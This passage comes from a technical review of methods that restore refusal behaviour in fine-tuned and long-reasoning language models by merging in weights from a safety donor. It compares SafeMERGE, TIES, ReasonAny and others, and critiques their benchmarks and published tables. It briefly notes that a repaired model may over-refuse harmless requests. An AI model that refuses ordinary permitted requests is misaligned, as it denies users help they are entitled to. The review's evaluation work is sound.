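The team compared SafeMERGE with three other repairs made after fine-tuning: RESTA, RESTA-Instruct and SafeLoRA. RESTA-Instruct is their name for merging the whole model with the instruction-tuned one, following Farn and colleagues. SafeLoRA, from Hsu and colleagues, projects the adapter's own update onto the safety subspace without adding anything from a donor. The comparison also included SafeInstruct, a training method that mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

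The table gives results, as percentages, for two of the four models after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For DirectHarm and HEx-PHI, which contain plain harmful requests, the figures are the share of responses that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe.

| Version | Llama-2-7B GSM8K | DirectHarm | HEx-PHI | Qwen-2.5-7B GSM8K | DirectHarm | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
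| Original aligned model | 22.67 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 54.60 | 14.20 | 13.20 |
| Fine-tuned | 27.37 | 27.80 | 16.40 | 77.00 | 22.10 | 17.30 |
| SafeInstruct | 26.00 | 7.50 | 6.20 | 77.80 | 12.50 | 11.30 |
| RESTA | 24.94 | 7.50 | 4.30 | 56.30 | 18.30 | 16.20 |
| RESTA-Instruct | 25.90 | 9.50 | 6.80 | 65.70 | 17.70 | 15.40 |
| SafeLoRA | 26.15 | 10.20 | 6.90 | 78.10 | 19.40 | 14.40 |
| SafeMERGE | 26.96 | 7.50 | 5.70 | 78.40 | 10.10 | 10.30 |

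In Llama-2, SafeMERGE cut harmful responses from 27.80% to 7.50% on DirectHarm and from 16.40% to 5.70% on HEx-PHI. RESTA did equally well on DirectHarm and better on HEx-PHI, but it lost about half of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning, while SafeMERGE kept about 90% of the gain. The difference in retained accuracy was larger after fine-tuning on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. RESTA was again safer, with an unsafe rate of 5.80% on DirectHarm against 8.10% for SafeMERGE. But RESTA's accuracy fell from 72.60% to 57.10%, close to the original model's 55.20%, while SafeMERGE scored 72.20%.

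For Llama-3.1, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5, SafeMERGE had a lower unsafe rate than the other three weight-repair methods on both benchmarks after every fine-tuning task. SafeLoRA usually kept accuracy high but restored less safety, perhaps because it can only remove parts of an update and doesn't merge in weights from a model that refuses harmful requests.

Some of SafeMERGE's advantage probably comes from its donor rather than its choice of layers. The repaired Qwen-2.5 model was safer than the original aligned model, at 10.10% against 14.20% on DirectHarm, so the method did more than restore lost behaviour. SafeMERGE's donor had extra safety training, unlike RESTA-Instruct's. A fairer test of the layer selection would give both methods the same donor. The threshold results agree with the main comparison, since merging more layers with the same donor improved safety but reduced accuracy.

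The losses from RESTA also look unusually large. When Bhardwaj and colleagues added their own safety vector to a Llama-2 model with a GSM8K adapter, its mathematics score did not change. In the SafeMERGE experiments, RESTA removed over 90% of Qwen-2.5's gain from fine-tuning. The different models and vectors may explain this gap, but the multiplier used for RESTA may also have been too large.

There is better evidence that the choice of layers matters. The team replaced the cosine with the Euclidean distance, which selects layers by how much they changed.

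| Model and selection rule | GSM8K | DirectHarm unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned, no repair | 78.24 | 28.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distance | 42.10 | 17.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cosine | 78.50 | 8.80 |
| Qwen-2-7B, fine-tuned, no repair | 70.13 | 25.30 |
| Qwen-2-7B, distance | 45.30 | 15.80 |
| Qwen-2-7B, cosine | 72.90 | 8.20 |

Selecting by distance was worse on both measures. The Llama model's accuracy fell more than 30 points below the original aligned model's 73.80%. Reversing the fine-tuning would only have returned accuracy to that level, so this merge must also have damaged abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

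The repairs had little effect on general ability. Scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and MMLU, a knowledge test, stayed within two points of the original model's under every repair. The MMLU result for Llama-2 is weak evidence, because the original model scored 23.60%, which is near chance on four-option questions and left little room to fall. ShieldGemma, used as a second judge, showed the same safety trends as Llama Guard. The team did not test jailbreaks.

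None of these models is a long-reasoning model. A model fine-tuned on GSM8K learns to write a few lines of working for an easy problem. Its adapter has about 1% as many parameters as the full model, while reasoning training often changes all the weights. A developer could still compute the same score, using θ_R − θ_S as the update if the reasoning model has a true safety-aligned predecessor, but they would have to search for τ again and measure reasoning on problems much harder than GSM8K's.

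### TIES

SafeMERGE treats a whole matrix as one unit, though a single matrix may contain both changes that help reasoning and changes that weaken refusals. TIES-Merging (Yadav and colleagues, 2023) treats each weight separately, using only the size and sign of each change. *RCP-Merging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its trimming and sign election steps.

The starting point is a reasoning model and a safety donor that grew from the same base. The developer subtracts θ_B from each to get two updates, and then takes three steps:

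1. **Trim.** In each update, keep only the largest changes, for example the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** At each position, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
3. **Merge.** At each position, average the nonzero changes that have the elected sign and ignore the others.

The developer multiplies the merged update by λ and adds it to θ_B. In the four-weight example below, trimming removes the smallest change from each update.

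| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning update | 6 | −4 | 3 | 1 |
| Safety update | 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Reasoning update, trimmed | 6 | −4 | 3 | 0 |
| Safety update, trimmed | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | + |
| Merged update | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A plain average of the updates would change the second weight by 0.5, which serves neither safety nor reasoning. TIES gives that weight the full safety change of 5 and keeps the full reasoning change at the third weight.

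The example also shows two weaknesses. At the second weight, the reasoning change disappears because the safety change is slightly larger. The election resembles a vote when there are many models, but with only two, the merge keeps the larger change in every conflict. If one update is several times as long as the other, as the refusal update was in Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, it will override the other in most conflicts, regardless of their importance. At the first weight, averaging cuts the reasoning change from 6 to 4 even though the two changes don't conflict.

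Trimming also risks damaging long reasoning. Yang, Wang and colleagues argue that the weights most important for it may have changed only slightly, so a method that favours large changes can delete or overwrite them. TIES was also unreliable on ordinary fine-tuned models. When Djuhera and colleagues replaced the linear average in SafeMERGE with TIES, it worked for Llama-2 on GSM8K but failed for Llama-2 on PubMedQA, for Llama-3.1 and for both Qwen models. DARE, which drops changes at random, did about as well as the linear average.

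### Using gradients to find important weights

The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight measures how quickly the loss changes as that weight changes. Methods that use gradients need example data and enough memory to compute them, but they don't rely on the assumption that a large change in a weight is an important one.

LED-Merging (Ma et al., 2025) addresses conflicts between safety and other abilities. *ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian et al., 2026) describes the method as using gradients to locate important neurons, selecting those that matter in both the base and the fine-tuned model, and separating the models' updates so that they don't interfere with each other.

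RCP-Merging keeps the reasoning model at full strength and adds only some of the donor's changes, so the result has the form θ_R + λ(m ⊙ (θ_S − θ_B)). For each weight, the method compares the weight's importance to the donor's field with a penalty for disturbing reasoning,

½ · (average of g²) · (θ_S − θ_R)²,

where g is the gradient of the reasoning model's loss on a reasoning example. The penalty is large when reasoning is sensitive to the weight and the two models disagree about its value. A majority vote over the donor's example data then decides whether the change goes in. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial donors, so they did not measure its value for restoring refusals.

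The published formulas appear to contain a sign error. The penalty enters the combined score as a negative number, and the rule accepts a change when most scores are negative. As written, the rule would favour the changes that harm reasoning most. A developer should check the released code before implementing the method from the paper.

### ReasonAny

ReasonAny, by the same first author as RCP-Merging, takes from the reasoning model only the weights where reasoning examples produce the smallest gradients. This is almost the opposite of RCP-Merging, which protects the weights where those gradients are large. Yang, Qian and colleagues designed ReasonAny to combine reasoning with any other specialty, and safety is one of three they tested. Their safety experiments used DeepSeek distillations and QwQ-32B-Preview, all long-reasoning models.

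The algorithm needs the common base θ_B, the reasoning model θ_R, the safety donor θ_S and two small sets of examples, D_R for reasoning and D_S for safety. It has five steps:

1. Compute the two updates, u_R = θ_R − θ_B and u_S = θ_S − θ_B.
2. Score every weight j in each model by its average absolute gradient,

   I_j(θ, D) = average over x in D of |∂𝓛(x; θ)/∂θ_j|.

   The safety donor's scores come from D_S, and the reasoning model's from D_R.
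3. Let N_S be the share p of weights with the largest scores in the safety donor. Let N_R be the share p with the smallest scores in the reasoning model.
4. Remove the overlap: T_S = N_S \ N_R and T_R = N_R \ N_S, where the backslash means "without the members of". A weight that was in both sets keeps its base value.
5. Make a mask m_S that is 1 on T_S and 0 elsewhere, and a mask m_R that does the same for T_R. The merged model is

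   θ_B + λ_S(m_S ⊙ u_S) + λ_R(m_R ⊙ u_R).

Yang, Qian and colleagues used the first 100 examples from a set of mathematical reasoning traces and the first 100 from a set of human preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They preferred p = 5% and a multiplier of 1 for both updates. Merging two 7-billion-parameter models took 76 seconds and 63 GB of GPU memory, compared with 33 seconds and 33 GB for plain averaging.

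At these settings, at least 90% of the merged model's weights are identical to those of the base model, which has neither safety alignment nor reasoning training. At most 5% come from the reasoning model, and the method doesn't scale them up to compensate. Even so, the team reports that the merged models kept much of their reasoning ability and were nearly as safe as their donors. It also found that results changed little as p varied from 1% to 10% and improved steadily as the multiplier rose to 1, the largest value tried.

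### The injection experiment

ReasonAny depends on the claim that long reasoning resides mainly in weights with small gradients. The first evidence is that reasoning models had smaller gradients than ordinary models across their attention layers. This is weak evidence because a model that already fits its test examples well will have small gradients on them. The result may show only that the reasoning models had learned to predict that kind of text.

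The main evidence comes from an injection experiment in which Yang, Qian and colleagues ranked a reasoning model's weights by gradient. They added the changes from reasoning training to the base model for only part of the ranking, then measured accuracy on GSM8K. Adding the changes for the highest-gradient weights destroyed the model's performance. The table shows the results for lower-ranked weights in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 family.

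| Reasoning changes added to the base model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.04 |
| Lowest 1% by gradient | 70.79 |
| Lowest 5% | 70.79 |
| Lowest 10% | 83.18 |
| Lowest 15% | 74.98 |
| Lowest 20% | 68.29 |
| Only those between 5% and 10% | 1.36 |
| Only those between 10% and 15% | 2.05 |
| Only those between 15% and 20% | 2.65 |
| Only those between 20% and 25% | 2.20 |
| All (reasoning model) | 84.83 |

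A tenth of the changes recovered nearly all of the difference between the base and the reasoning model. Yang, Qian and colleagues say that the pattern also appeared in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama families. But the rest of the table gives several reasons to doubt their interpretation.

Adding the lowest 5% raised accuracy by only 0.75 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error of a score near 70% is about 1.3 points, and the gain could easily be chance. Adding changes to these weights should have little effect, good or bad, because their gradients are small, which means that small changes to them barely affect the loss.

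The whole improvement therefore appears when the 5–10% band is added to the lowest 5%, yet that band alone reduces accuracy to 1.36%. For both results to hold, the changes in the 5–10% band must be destructive alone but very useful when combined with those in the lowest 5%, which have almost no visible effect by themselves. This is possible because weights interact, but it is a much more complicated explanation than reasoning being stored in low-gradient weights.

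Yang, Qian and colleagues conclude from the falling scores at 15% and 20% that changes with higher gradients interfere with reasoning. This does not hold in general, because the reasoning model in the last row of the table includes every high-gradient change and has the best score. A more natural explanation is that the changes depend on one another, so adding some without the others breaks the model. The collapse caused by adding only the highest-gradient changes also fits this explanation, because the model is most sensitive to those weights.

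A small gradient at the end of training also doesn't show whether a weight matters. Suppose the loss is (w₁ − 3)², and a second weight, w₂, has no effect on it. Training moves w₁ from 0 to 3. Both weights then have a gradient of zero, but resetting w₁ to 0 would raise the loss by 9, while resetting w₂ would not change it.

The 7-billion-parameter pair has a separate problem. The experiment measures reasoning changes from Qwen2.5-7B, but the distilled model descends from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so some of the 13-point gain on GSM8K may come from the extra mathematical pretraining. This problem doesn't affect the 14-billion-parameter Qwen or the Llama distillation.

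GSM8K is a poor measure of long reasoning because the base model already solves 70% of it. The same experiment would be more convincing on competition problems, which models need long traces to solve.

The injection results don't explain why the complete method works. At its preferred setting of 5%, ReasonAny scored 86.28% on GSM8K, but the lowest 5% of reasoning changes alone scored 70.79%, and the safety donor scored 69.42%. In a separate test of step 4, removing the overlap raised accuracy from 70.79% to 79.45% when p was 1%. If the two sets were unrelated, they would share about 1% of their selected weights at that setting, and removing so few would be unlikely to add nearly nine points. A different overlap, or a difference between the set-ups, could explain the gain.

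The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a developer can add the lowest-gradient changes to the base model without breaking it, which isn't true of other small subsets. It doesn't show that those changes contain the model's reasoning ability. A developer can still try ReasonAny because of its benchmark results, but has little basis for predicting when it will fail.

### Protecting the markers around the reasoning trace

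A merge can preserve a model's reasoning ability but disrupt its use of the markers that open and close its reasoning trace, which an instruction-tuned donor doesn't write. If the merged model omits the closing marker, nothing separates its reasoning from its answer.

In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add an instruction-tuned model's update, θ_S − θ_B, to a reasoning model. They found that the main directions of this update are nearly at right angles to those of the reasoning update, with similarities below 0.1 throughout the network. They note that this does not guarantee that the merged model will keep the trace format.

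Their method therefore changes the update before adding it. They run the reasoning model on a small set of reasoning examples and record what each weight matrix receives as input at the marker tokens. Let H be a matrix with those inputs as its columns. They replace the update ΔW with

ΔW(I − HH⁺),

where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H, a kind of inverse that exists even when H is not square. The bracketed term deletes the part of each row of ΔW that responds to the recorded inputs. (The paper writes the same projection with every matrix flattened into one long vector.)

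For example, suppose the input at a marker is (1, 0) and one row of the update is (2, 5). Adding this row would change the output at the marker by 2. The projection turns the row into (0, 5), which has no effect at the marker but still changes the output by 5 at another token whose input is (0, 1).

Huang, Liu and colleagues also bound how much the projected update can shift the model's next-token probabilities at the markers. The bound shrinks with the square of the update's size, and they treat it as approximately zero, but an instruction-tuning update may not be small enough for that. The projection also limits the update's effect on each matrix's output only for the recorded inputs. Attention heads bring information to the marker from earlier tokens, which the update affects, so the inputs in the merged model will differ somewhat from those in H.

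The second stage gives each attention head its own multiplier, λ_k, in place of one λ for the whole update. The team takes a small set of prompts with explicit instructions and computes

alignment − ρ · leakage.

Alignment measures how much the parts of the response governed by an instruction attend to it, and leakage measures how much unrelated parts do. The score penalizes leakage with weight ρ. The method approximates the score with a quadratic curve around λ_k = 1 and chooses multipliers that increase the score. It estimates the curve from ordinary runs of the model, without computing gradients.

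The method is meant to improve instruction following, such as obeying a required format or length. Huang, Liu and colleagues report that it greatly improved results on four tests of this ability and maintained reasoning performance on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code, science and other general abilities. These benchmarks don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the method is untested as a way to restore safety.

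Either stage could cause problems if a developer used it for safety without changes, because a harmful request is also an instruction. Strengthening the model's attention to it could increase compliance as easily as refusal. A safety version would need a different score, perhaps one based on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals.

The first stage of RAIN-Merging is designed to leave the model's processing of the trace markers unchanged, so it might preserve a safety flaw along with the format. Yin and colleagues found that in poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal signal drops over the fixed tokens that end the trace and begin the answer. If Yang, Yu and colleagues are right that the signal falls at the first generated token, protecting the opening marker could cause a similar problem. A developer could test for this by adding the same safety vector with and without the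 projection and comparing both the unsafe rates and the share of responses with a complete trace.

### Checking that the selection helps

A selective method has more parts than a plain merge, and a good result may come from only some of them. The donor might be unusually safe, or changing fewer weights might be enough to protect reasoning, whichever weights they are. Comparing three merges with the same donor and the same search procedure can separate these explanations:

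- the update applied to the whole model
- the update applied to the weights or layers that the method selects
- the update applied to the same number of weights or layers, chosen at random

If a method selects individual weights, the developer should compare its mask with several random masks that select the same number of weights in each matrix. If the random masks work as well, the method's score isn't improving the selection, and a simpler merge is enough.

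The extra settings also make the final check on unused prompts more important. Five thresholds and five values of α give 25 candidates. In the earlier example, where every candidate had a true unsafe rate of 10%, the lowest measured rate among five candidates was about 8%. Among 25, it would be about 7%.

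## Measured safety gains and reasoning losses in merged reasoning models

Most of the evidence on weight repairs comes from ordinary fine-tuned models. Yang, Qian and colleagues provide the fullest measurements for merged long-reasoning models. They compared ReasonAny, their method of merging a small selection of weights, with six other methods, and scored each merged model on harmful requests and hard reasoning problems.

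### The 7-billion-parameter comparison

The reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the donor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after extra safety training with a low-rank adapter. The main safety test was HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful requests. A fine-tuned Llama-2-13B classifier judged the responses. The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of responses judged unsafe.

Let h_R, h_S and h_M be the unsafe rates of the reasoning model, the donor and the merged model. The merge recovers this share of the safety gap:

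(h_R − h_M) / (h_R − h_S).

Here the gap is 38 percentage points (46% − 8%). The linear average has an unsafe rate of 31%, so it recovers 15 of those points, or 39% of the gap.

| Model | HarmBench unsafe rate (%) | Gap recovered (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME24 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 46 | – | 87.23 | 86.20 | 60.00 | 31.25 |
| Safety donor | 8 | – | 69.42 | 74.00 | 13.33 | 9.32 |
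| Linear average | 31 | 39 | 50.42 | 43.80 | 0.00 | 45.56 |
| Task arithmetic | 40 | 16 | 62.17 | 42.80 | 6.67 | 25.96 |
| LED-Merging | 36 | 26 | 72.48 | 60.60 | 10.00 | 8.79 |
| ReasonAny | 8 | 100 | 86.28 | 69.40 | 33.33 | 9.32 |
| TIES | 2 | output collapse | 0.83 | 2.60 | 6.67 | 2,419.98 |
| DARE | 0 | output collapse | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 505,969.92 |
| FuseLLM | 1 | output collapse | 1.81 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 44.31 |

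Linear averaging and task arithmetic did badly on both safety and reasoning. The linear average solved none of the 30 AIME problems, while the reasoning model solved 18. Both merges scored below the donor on all three mathematics tests, so they lost more than the gain from reasoning training.

Even the partial safety gains of the linear average and task arithmetic are doubtful. In a second test, a classifier scores the harmfulness of responses, up to a maximum of 4. The reasoning model scored 1.91, the linear average 2.08 and task arithmetic 2.31, so both merges were less safe than the model they were meant to repair. ReasonAny again did well, scoring 1.19 against the donor's 1.18. On SafeChain, where OpenAI's o4-mini rates safety from 0 to 5, ReasonAny scored 4.86, between the reasoning model's 4.61 and the donor's 4.90.

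None of the paper's benchmarks measures over-refusal, so the ReasonAny model may also be refusing harmless requests.

### What ReasonAny cost in reasoning

Yang, Qian and colleagues describe ReasonAny as "recovering 98.91% of reasoning capability". That figure is the merged model's GSM8K score (86.28) divided by the reasoning model's (87.23). The same calculation gives 81% on MATH-500 and 56% on AIME24, where the number of solved problems fell from 18 to 10. On MATH-500, the merged model scored 4.6 points below the donor, which had no long-reasoning training.

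Each AIME score has a standard error of about 9 points, so the size of that fall is uncertain. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the score fell by 16.8 points, more than six times the standard error of the fall. The average score on the five reasoning benchmarks, two of which test programming, fell from 68.1 to 56.1.

GSM8K is a particularly bad choice for the headline figure. The donor scored lower on its grade-school problems than on the competition problems in MATH-500, so the scores may depend partly on whether a model writes its final answer in the format the scoring script requires.

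ReasonAny uses example traces to pick reasoning weights. When the team repeated the merge with traces from two other sources, the unsafe rate stayed at or below 8%, but reasoning performance varied.

| Source of reasoning examples | HarmBench unsafe rate (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k-math (default) | 8 | 86.28 | 69.40 | 33.33 |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 8 | 86.13 | 76.20 | 30.00 |
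| OpenCodeReasoning | 3 | 80.06 | 67.90 | 23.33 |

In all three cases, the merged model solved 7 to 10 of the AIME problems, so the loss doesn't depend on one particular set of examples.

The test settings could have exaggerated the reasoning loss. The reasoning model was allowed up to 32,768 tokens and the donor up to 4,096, but the paper gives no limit for the merged models. A limit of 4,096 would cut off many AIME traces before the answer. It could also make a model look safer, because a trace cut off early may end before any harmful instructions.

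The merged model may also have stopped reasoning at length. The paper presents the model's answer to a grade-school problem about vacuum cleaners as an example of preserved long reasoning. The answer is correct, but it is a short list of nine steps, much like what an ordinary instruction-tuned model writes. One easy problem proves little either way. Response lengths, or how often the merged models write a reasoning trace, would settle the question, but the paper reports neither.

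### Why collapsed models look safest

DARE, FuseLLM and TIES have the lowest HarmBench unsafe rates at this size, at 0%, 1% and 2%, but the models they produce can barely solve grade-school problems. All three models are safer than the donor, so by the formula they recover 116–121% of the gap.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. Perplexity was about 2,420 for TIES and 506,000 for DARE, which indicates that their output had collapsed. The HarmBench classifier checks each response for harmful content, so a model that produced only incoherent or empty text would score 0%, the best possible result.

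Yang, Qian and colleagues recognise this problem and mark the collapsed results in their table. The other safety tests didn't reliably expose it either. TIES and DARE both scored 4.86 on SafeChain, the same as ReasonAny, and FuseLLM had the best harmfulness score in the comparison, at 0.87.

Perplexity does not catch every failure. FuseLLM, a method for matching the merged model's word probabilities to those of its sources, had a perplexity of 44.31, slightly better than the linear average. Yet it scored 0.00 on both parts of ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which random guessing would score about 25, so it was probably not giving any readable answers.

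The same problem affects one of the team's ablation experiments, which each remove one part of the method. Without the step that selects reasoning weights, the merged model's GSM8K score fell to 0.15, but its HarmBench unsafe rate was 8%, the same as with the complete method.

Without the step that selects safety weights, the unsafe rate rose to 18% and AIME24 fell to 16.67. The paper doesn't specify what replaced the missing step, so the ablation can't show how much each part contributes to safety. The unsafe rate might suggest that most of the safety gain comes from discarding the reasoning update and only a little from the donor, but the model's harmfulness score was 2.39, worse than the reasoning model's. Its GSM8K score was 86.13, whereas adding only the lowest-gradient 5% of reasoning changes to the base model had given 70.79.

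### Larger models and Llama

The team repeated the comparison on three more DeepSeek distillations, each with a safety-tuned donor of the same size.

| Model | HarmBench unsafe rate (%) | Gap recovered (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 14B:** reasoning model | 21 | – | 86.43 | 92.40 | 63.33 |
| Safety donor | 6 | – | 75.74 | 76.60 | 20.00 |
| Linear average | 10 | 73 | 50.57 | 80.80 | 13.33 |
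| Task arithmetic | 9 | 80 | 81.96 | 81.00 | 36.67 |
| ReasonAny | 3 | 120 | 85.44 | 83.20 | 46.67 |
| **Qwen 32B:** reasoning model | 26 | – | 94.90 | 94.20 | 73.33 |
| Safety donor | 4 | – | 83.02 | 82.20 | 23.33 |
| Linear average | 6 | 91 | 82.34 | 81.20 | 16.67 |
| Task arithmetic | 11 | 68 | 78.39 | 82.80 | 30.00 |
| ReasonAny | 4 | 100 | 91.53 | 92.40 | 56.67 |
| **Llama 8B:** reasoning model | 30 | – | 85.12 | 64.40 | 33.33 |
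| Safety donor | 2 | – | 57.54 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Linear average | 4 | 93 | 75.28 | 37.40 | 6.67 |
| Task arithmetic | 16 | 50 | 63.23 | 22.80 | 0.00 |
| ReasonAny | 2 | 100 | 77.77 | 52.30 | 13.33 |

Linear averaging recovered far more of the safety gap here than at 7B (73–93%), but it still removed about four-fifths of each model's AIME score. The recovered shares are rough, especially at 14B, where the whole gap is 15 points, so a sampling error of one or two points changes the share by around 10 percentage points.

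The linear average of the 14-billion-parameter models scored about 51 on GSM8K, against the reasoning model's 86. Output collapse doesn't explain the gap, because the merges at this size had normal perplexities, between 5.95 and 6.75. The linear average also solved 81% of MATH-500 and 89% of the HumanEval programming problems, so its low GSM8K score more likely reflects a problem with the form of its answers than a loss of grade-school arithmetic.

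At 14B and 32B, where TIES produced coherent output, its unsafe rates were 56% and 46%, roughly twice those of the unrepaired reasoning models. This makes it even less likely that its 2% unsafe rate at 7B had anything to do with refusals.

ReasonAny's unsafe rate was equal to or lower than its donor's in every pair with a HarmBench result. The team also merged QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Qwen's own developers. The merged model and its donor both had a harmfulness score of 1.20, compared with 1.72 for the reasoning model, but the merge lowered the AIME score from 53.33 to 36.67.

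Across all five pairs, the reasoning models succeeded on 85 of 150 AIME attempts and the ReasonAny models on 56, about a third fewer. The average over the five reasoning benchmarks fell by 12.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 13.6 for the Llama model, but by only 5.6 to 7.1 for the three larger models.

### How fair the comparison is to simple merges

ReasonAny was tuned more than the other methods, which gave it an advantage. The team tried nine combinations of ReasonAny's two settings on some of the benchmarks used in the comparison, including GSM8K and HarmBench, and adopted the best. It used fixed, recommended settings for the other methods.

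The paper doesn't give the value of α for the linear average. If it was 0.5, the usual default, the average was well past the point where the Qwen3 models tested by Lan and colleagues lost most of their reasoning advantage. The AIME score of zero therefore doesn't rule out a useful average with a smaller donor share, though nobody has shown that this would restore refusals in these models.

The task arithmetic result is also easy to misread. As the paper describes it, this baseline scales both updates by 0.3 and adds them to the base:

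θ_B + 0.3(θ_R − θ_B) + 0.3(θ_S − θ_B).

The merged model keeps only 30% of the reasoning update, and the comparison doesn't include adding a safety vector to the complete reasoning model. The poor AIME scores are therefore not evidence against that repair.

### Mismatched ancestry at 7B

The unusually bad results at 7B may come from a mismatch between the reasoning model and the common base. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that the reasoning model descends from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the common base was the general Qwen2.5-7B. The "reasoning update" in these merges therefore includes a long stage of mathematical pretraining. Yang, Qian and colleagues don't discuss this, so its link to the bad results is an inference.

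The pattern of collapse is consistent with the mismatch being the cause. With the mismatched reasoning model, DARE's perplexity was 505,970 for the safety donor, 750,247 for a medical donor and over 107 million for a financial one. In the safety merges of the other Qwen and Llama models, which used the same settings, it was between 5.95 and 10.58. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the Llama model is only slightly larger than the mismatched one.

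DARE's settings would make a very large update more likely to damage the network. With a drop rate of 0.9 and a merging weight of 0.3, a tenth of the entries change by three times their original amount and the rest don't change. A network might still work after this if the original changes are small, but not if they include an extra round of pretraining.

Another result supports this. When Yang, Si and colleagues averaged this reasoning model equally with its actual starting checkpoint, the merged model kept most of the reasoning model's accuracy in mathematics. The benchmarks differ, but accuracy did not fall close to zero, as it had on AIME24.

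Mismatched ancestry can't explain all the losses, because linear averaging also removed most of the AIME score in the 14B, 32B and Llama pairs, whose members share a base. At most, it explains the collapsed output and poor recovery of safety at 7B. A difference in settings outside the weights could have a similar effect. A developer could test the ancestry explanation by using Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base and a safety-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the donor.

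### Errors in the published tables

Some of the paper's numbers can't be right. The 7-billion-parameter safety and biomedicine tables report merges with different donors, but the linear average, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and LED-Merging each have the same GSM8K and MATH-500 scores in both tables. FuseLLM differs by 0.01. Five methods could not plausibly each keep the same scores on more than 1,800 problems when the donor changes, so at least one table must contain results copied from somewhere else.

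The Llama tables have the same problem, and in them it also affects the donor models' scores. A safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a medical Llama model both score 57.54 on GSM8K, 3.00 on MATH-500 and 0.00 on AIME24. Mou and colleagues measured about 46 on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B with or without a safety adapter, so 3.00 looks far too low for the safety donor. The copied scores may belong to the medical model. If so, the GSM8K and MATH-500 losses in the safety table are unreliable for all the simpler merges.

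At 7B, the AIME scores do differ between the two tables. The linear average scored 0.00 with the safety donor and 16.67 with the medical donor, so the fall to zero was not copied from the medical table.

ReasonAny's own results are inconsistent too. At 7B, its harmfulness and SafeChain scores are 1.19 and 4.86 in the main comparison but 0.84 and 4.94 in the ablation, although all the reasoning scores agree. The ablation values exactly match those of the Llama merge, so someone probably copied them into the wrong row, and the main table's 1.19 is the more reliable figure. ReasonAny's MATH-500 score of 69.40 also appears in both the safety and biomedicine tables, which casts some doubt on the 16.8-point loss.

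Other errors affect particular comparisons:

- In the QwQ table, the HarmBench column repeats the SafeChain column, with values such as 4.83 that can't be attack success rates. There is no usable HarmBench result for that model.
- The unmerged 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scores 76.63 on HumanEval in one table and 89.61 in another. ReasonAny's loss on that test is either 12 or 25 points, depending on which is correct.
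- The text describes 91.53 and 94.90 as average reasoning scores at 32B, but they are GSM8K scores. The averages over the five reasoning benchmarks are 74.7 and 81.8, so the true loss is about twice as large.
- A printed sample labelled as DARE is coherent and reaches the right answer, despite that model's enormous perplexity. The sample labelled as LED-Merging is gibberish, although LED-Merging scored 72.48 on GSM8K. The two labels may be the wrong way round.

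The peer-reviewed version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 has more experiments than the January preprint but keeps the same main tables, and the copied scores and conflicting safety results remain. The HarmBench rates for the 7B, 14B, 32B and Llama models show no such duplication, but they deserve some caution because they come from the same paper.

### The lack of independent results

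There seem to be no independent harm-benchmark scores for long-reasoning models averaged with a safety donor. This matters more than usual because the central result is surprising. ReasonAny leaves most weights at their unaligned base values and still matches the donor, whereas in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixing in even a small share of the base model removed most of a model's advantage on a toxicity test. The results don't contradict each other, since ReasonAny changes a few weights fully and the other study changed all of them slightly, but ReasonAny's success is still not easy to predict from them.

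The largest independent set of HarmBench results for merged models comes from *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 120 ordinary merges. These covered three instruction-tuned models and two added skills, using four merging methods at five strengths. The paper reports GSM8K accuracy beside every safety score because a merge that has lost its abilities can appear safe.

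In their experiments, the four methods gave average unsafe rates within 3.5 points of one another, and the skill being added affected the rate much more than the choice of method did. In the ReasonAny comparison at 7B, methods differed by up to 40 points. This larger spread could be because reasoning training changes models much more, or because the models compared were poorly matched.

Ma, Shi and colleagues also found that HarmBench scores can improve for reasons unrelated to safety. Adding a mathematics skill lowered the unsafe rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 20% to as little as 9%. The team inspected the responses and traced most of the improvement to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. An 11-point scoring artefact would account for most of the 15-point safety gap in the 14-billion-parameter ReasonAny comparison.

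The closest independent evidence on the same reasoning models comes from training with low-rank adapters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's best 7-billion-parameter checkpoints lost no accuracy on AIME24, whereas ReasonAny lost 8 of 18 solved problems. Training did much less damage to this model's reasoning than any merge in the ReasonAny comparison. The safety scores can't be compared directly because the two teams used different harmful prompts and judges.

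## Testing the repaired model

Published results for merged reasoning models are too few and too unreliable to predict whether a particular merge will work, so a developer has to test each repaired model before releasing it. This requires several tests because the unsafe rate alone is a poor guide. The rate falls when a model learns to refuse harmful requests, but also when it refuses nearly everything, fails to finish its answers, or produces collapsed output that a judge scores as safe.

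| Test | Failure it catches |
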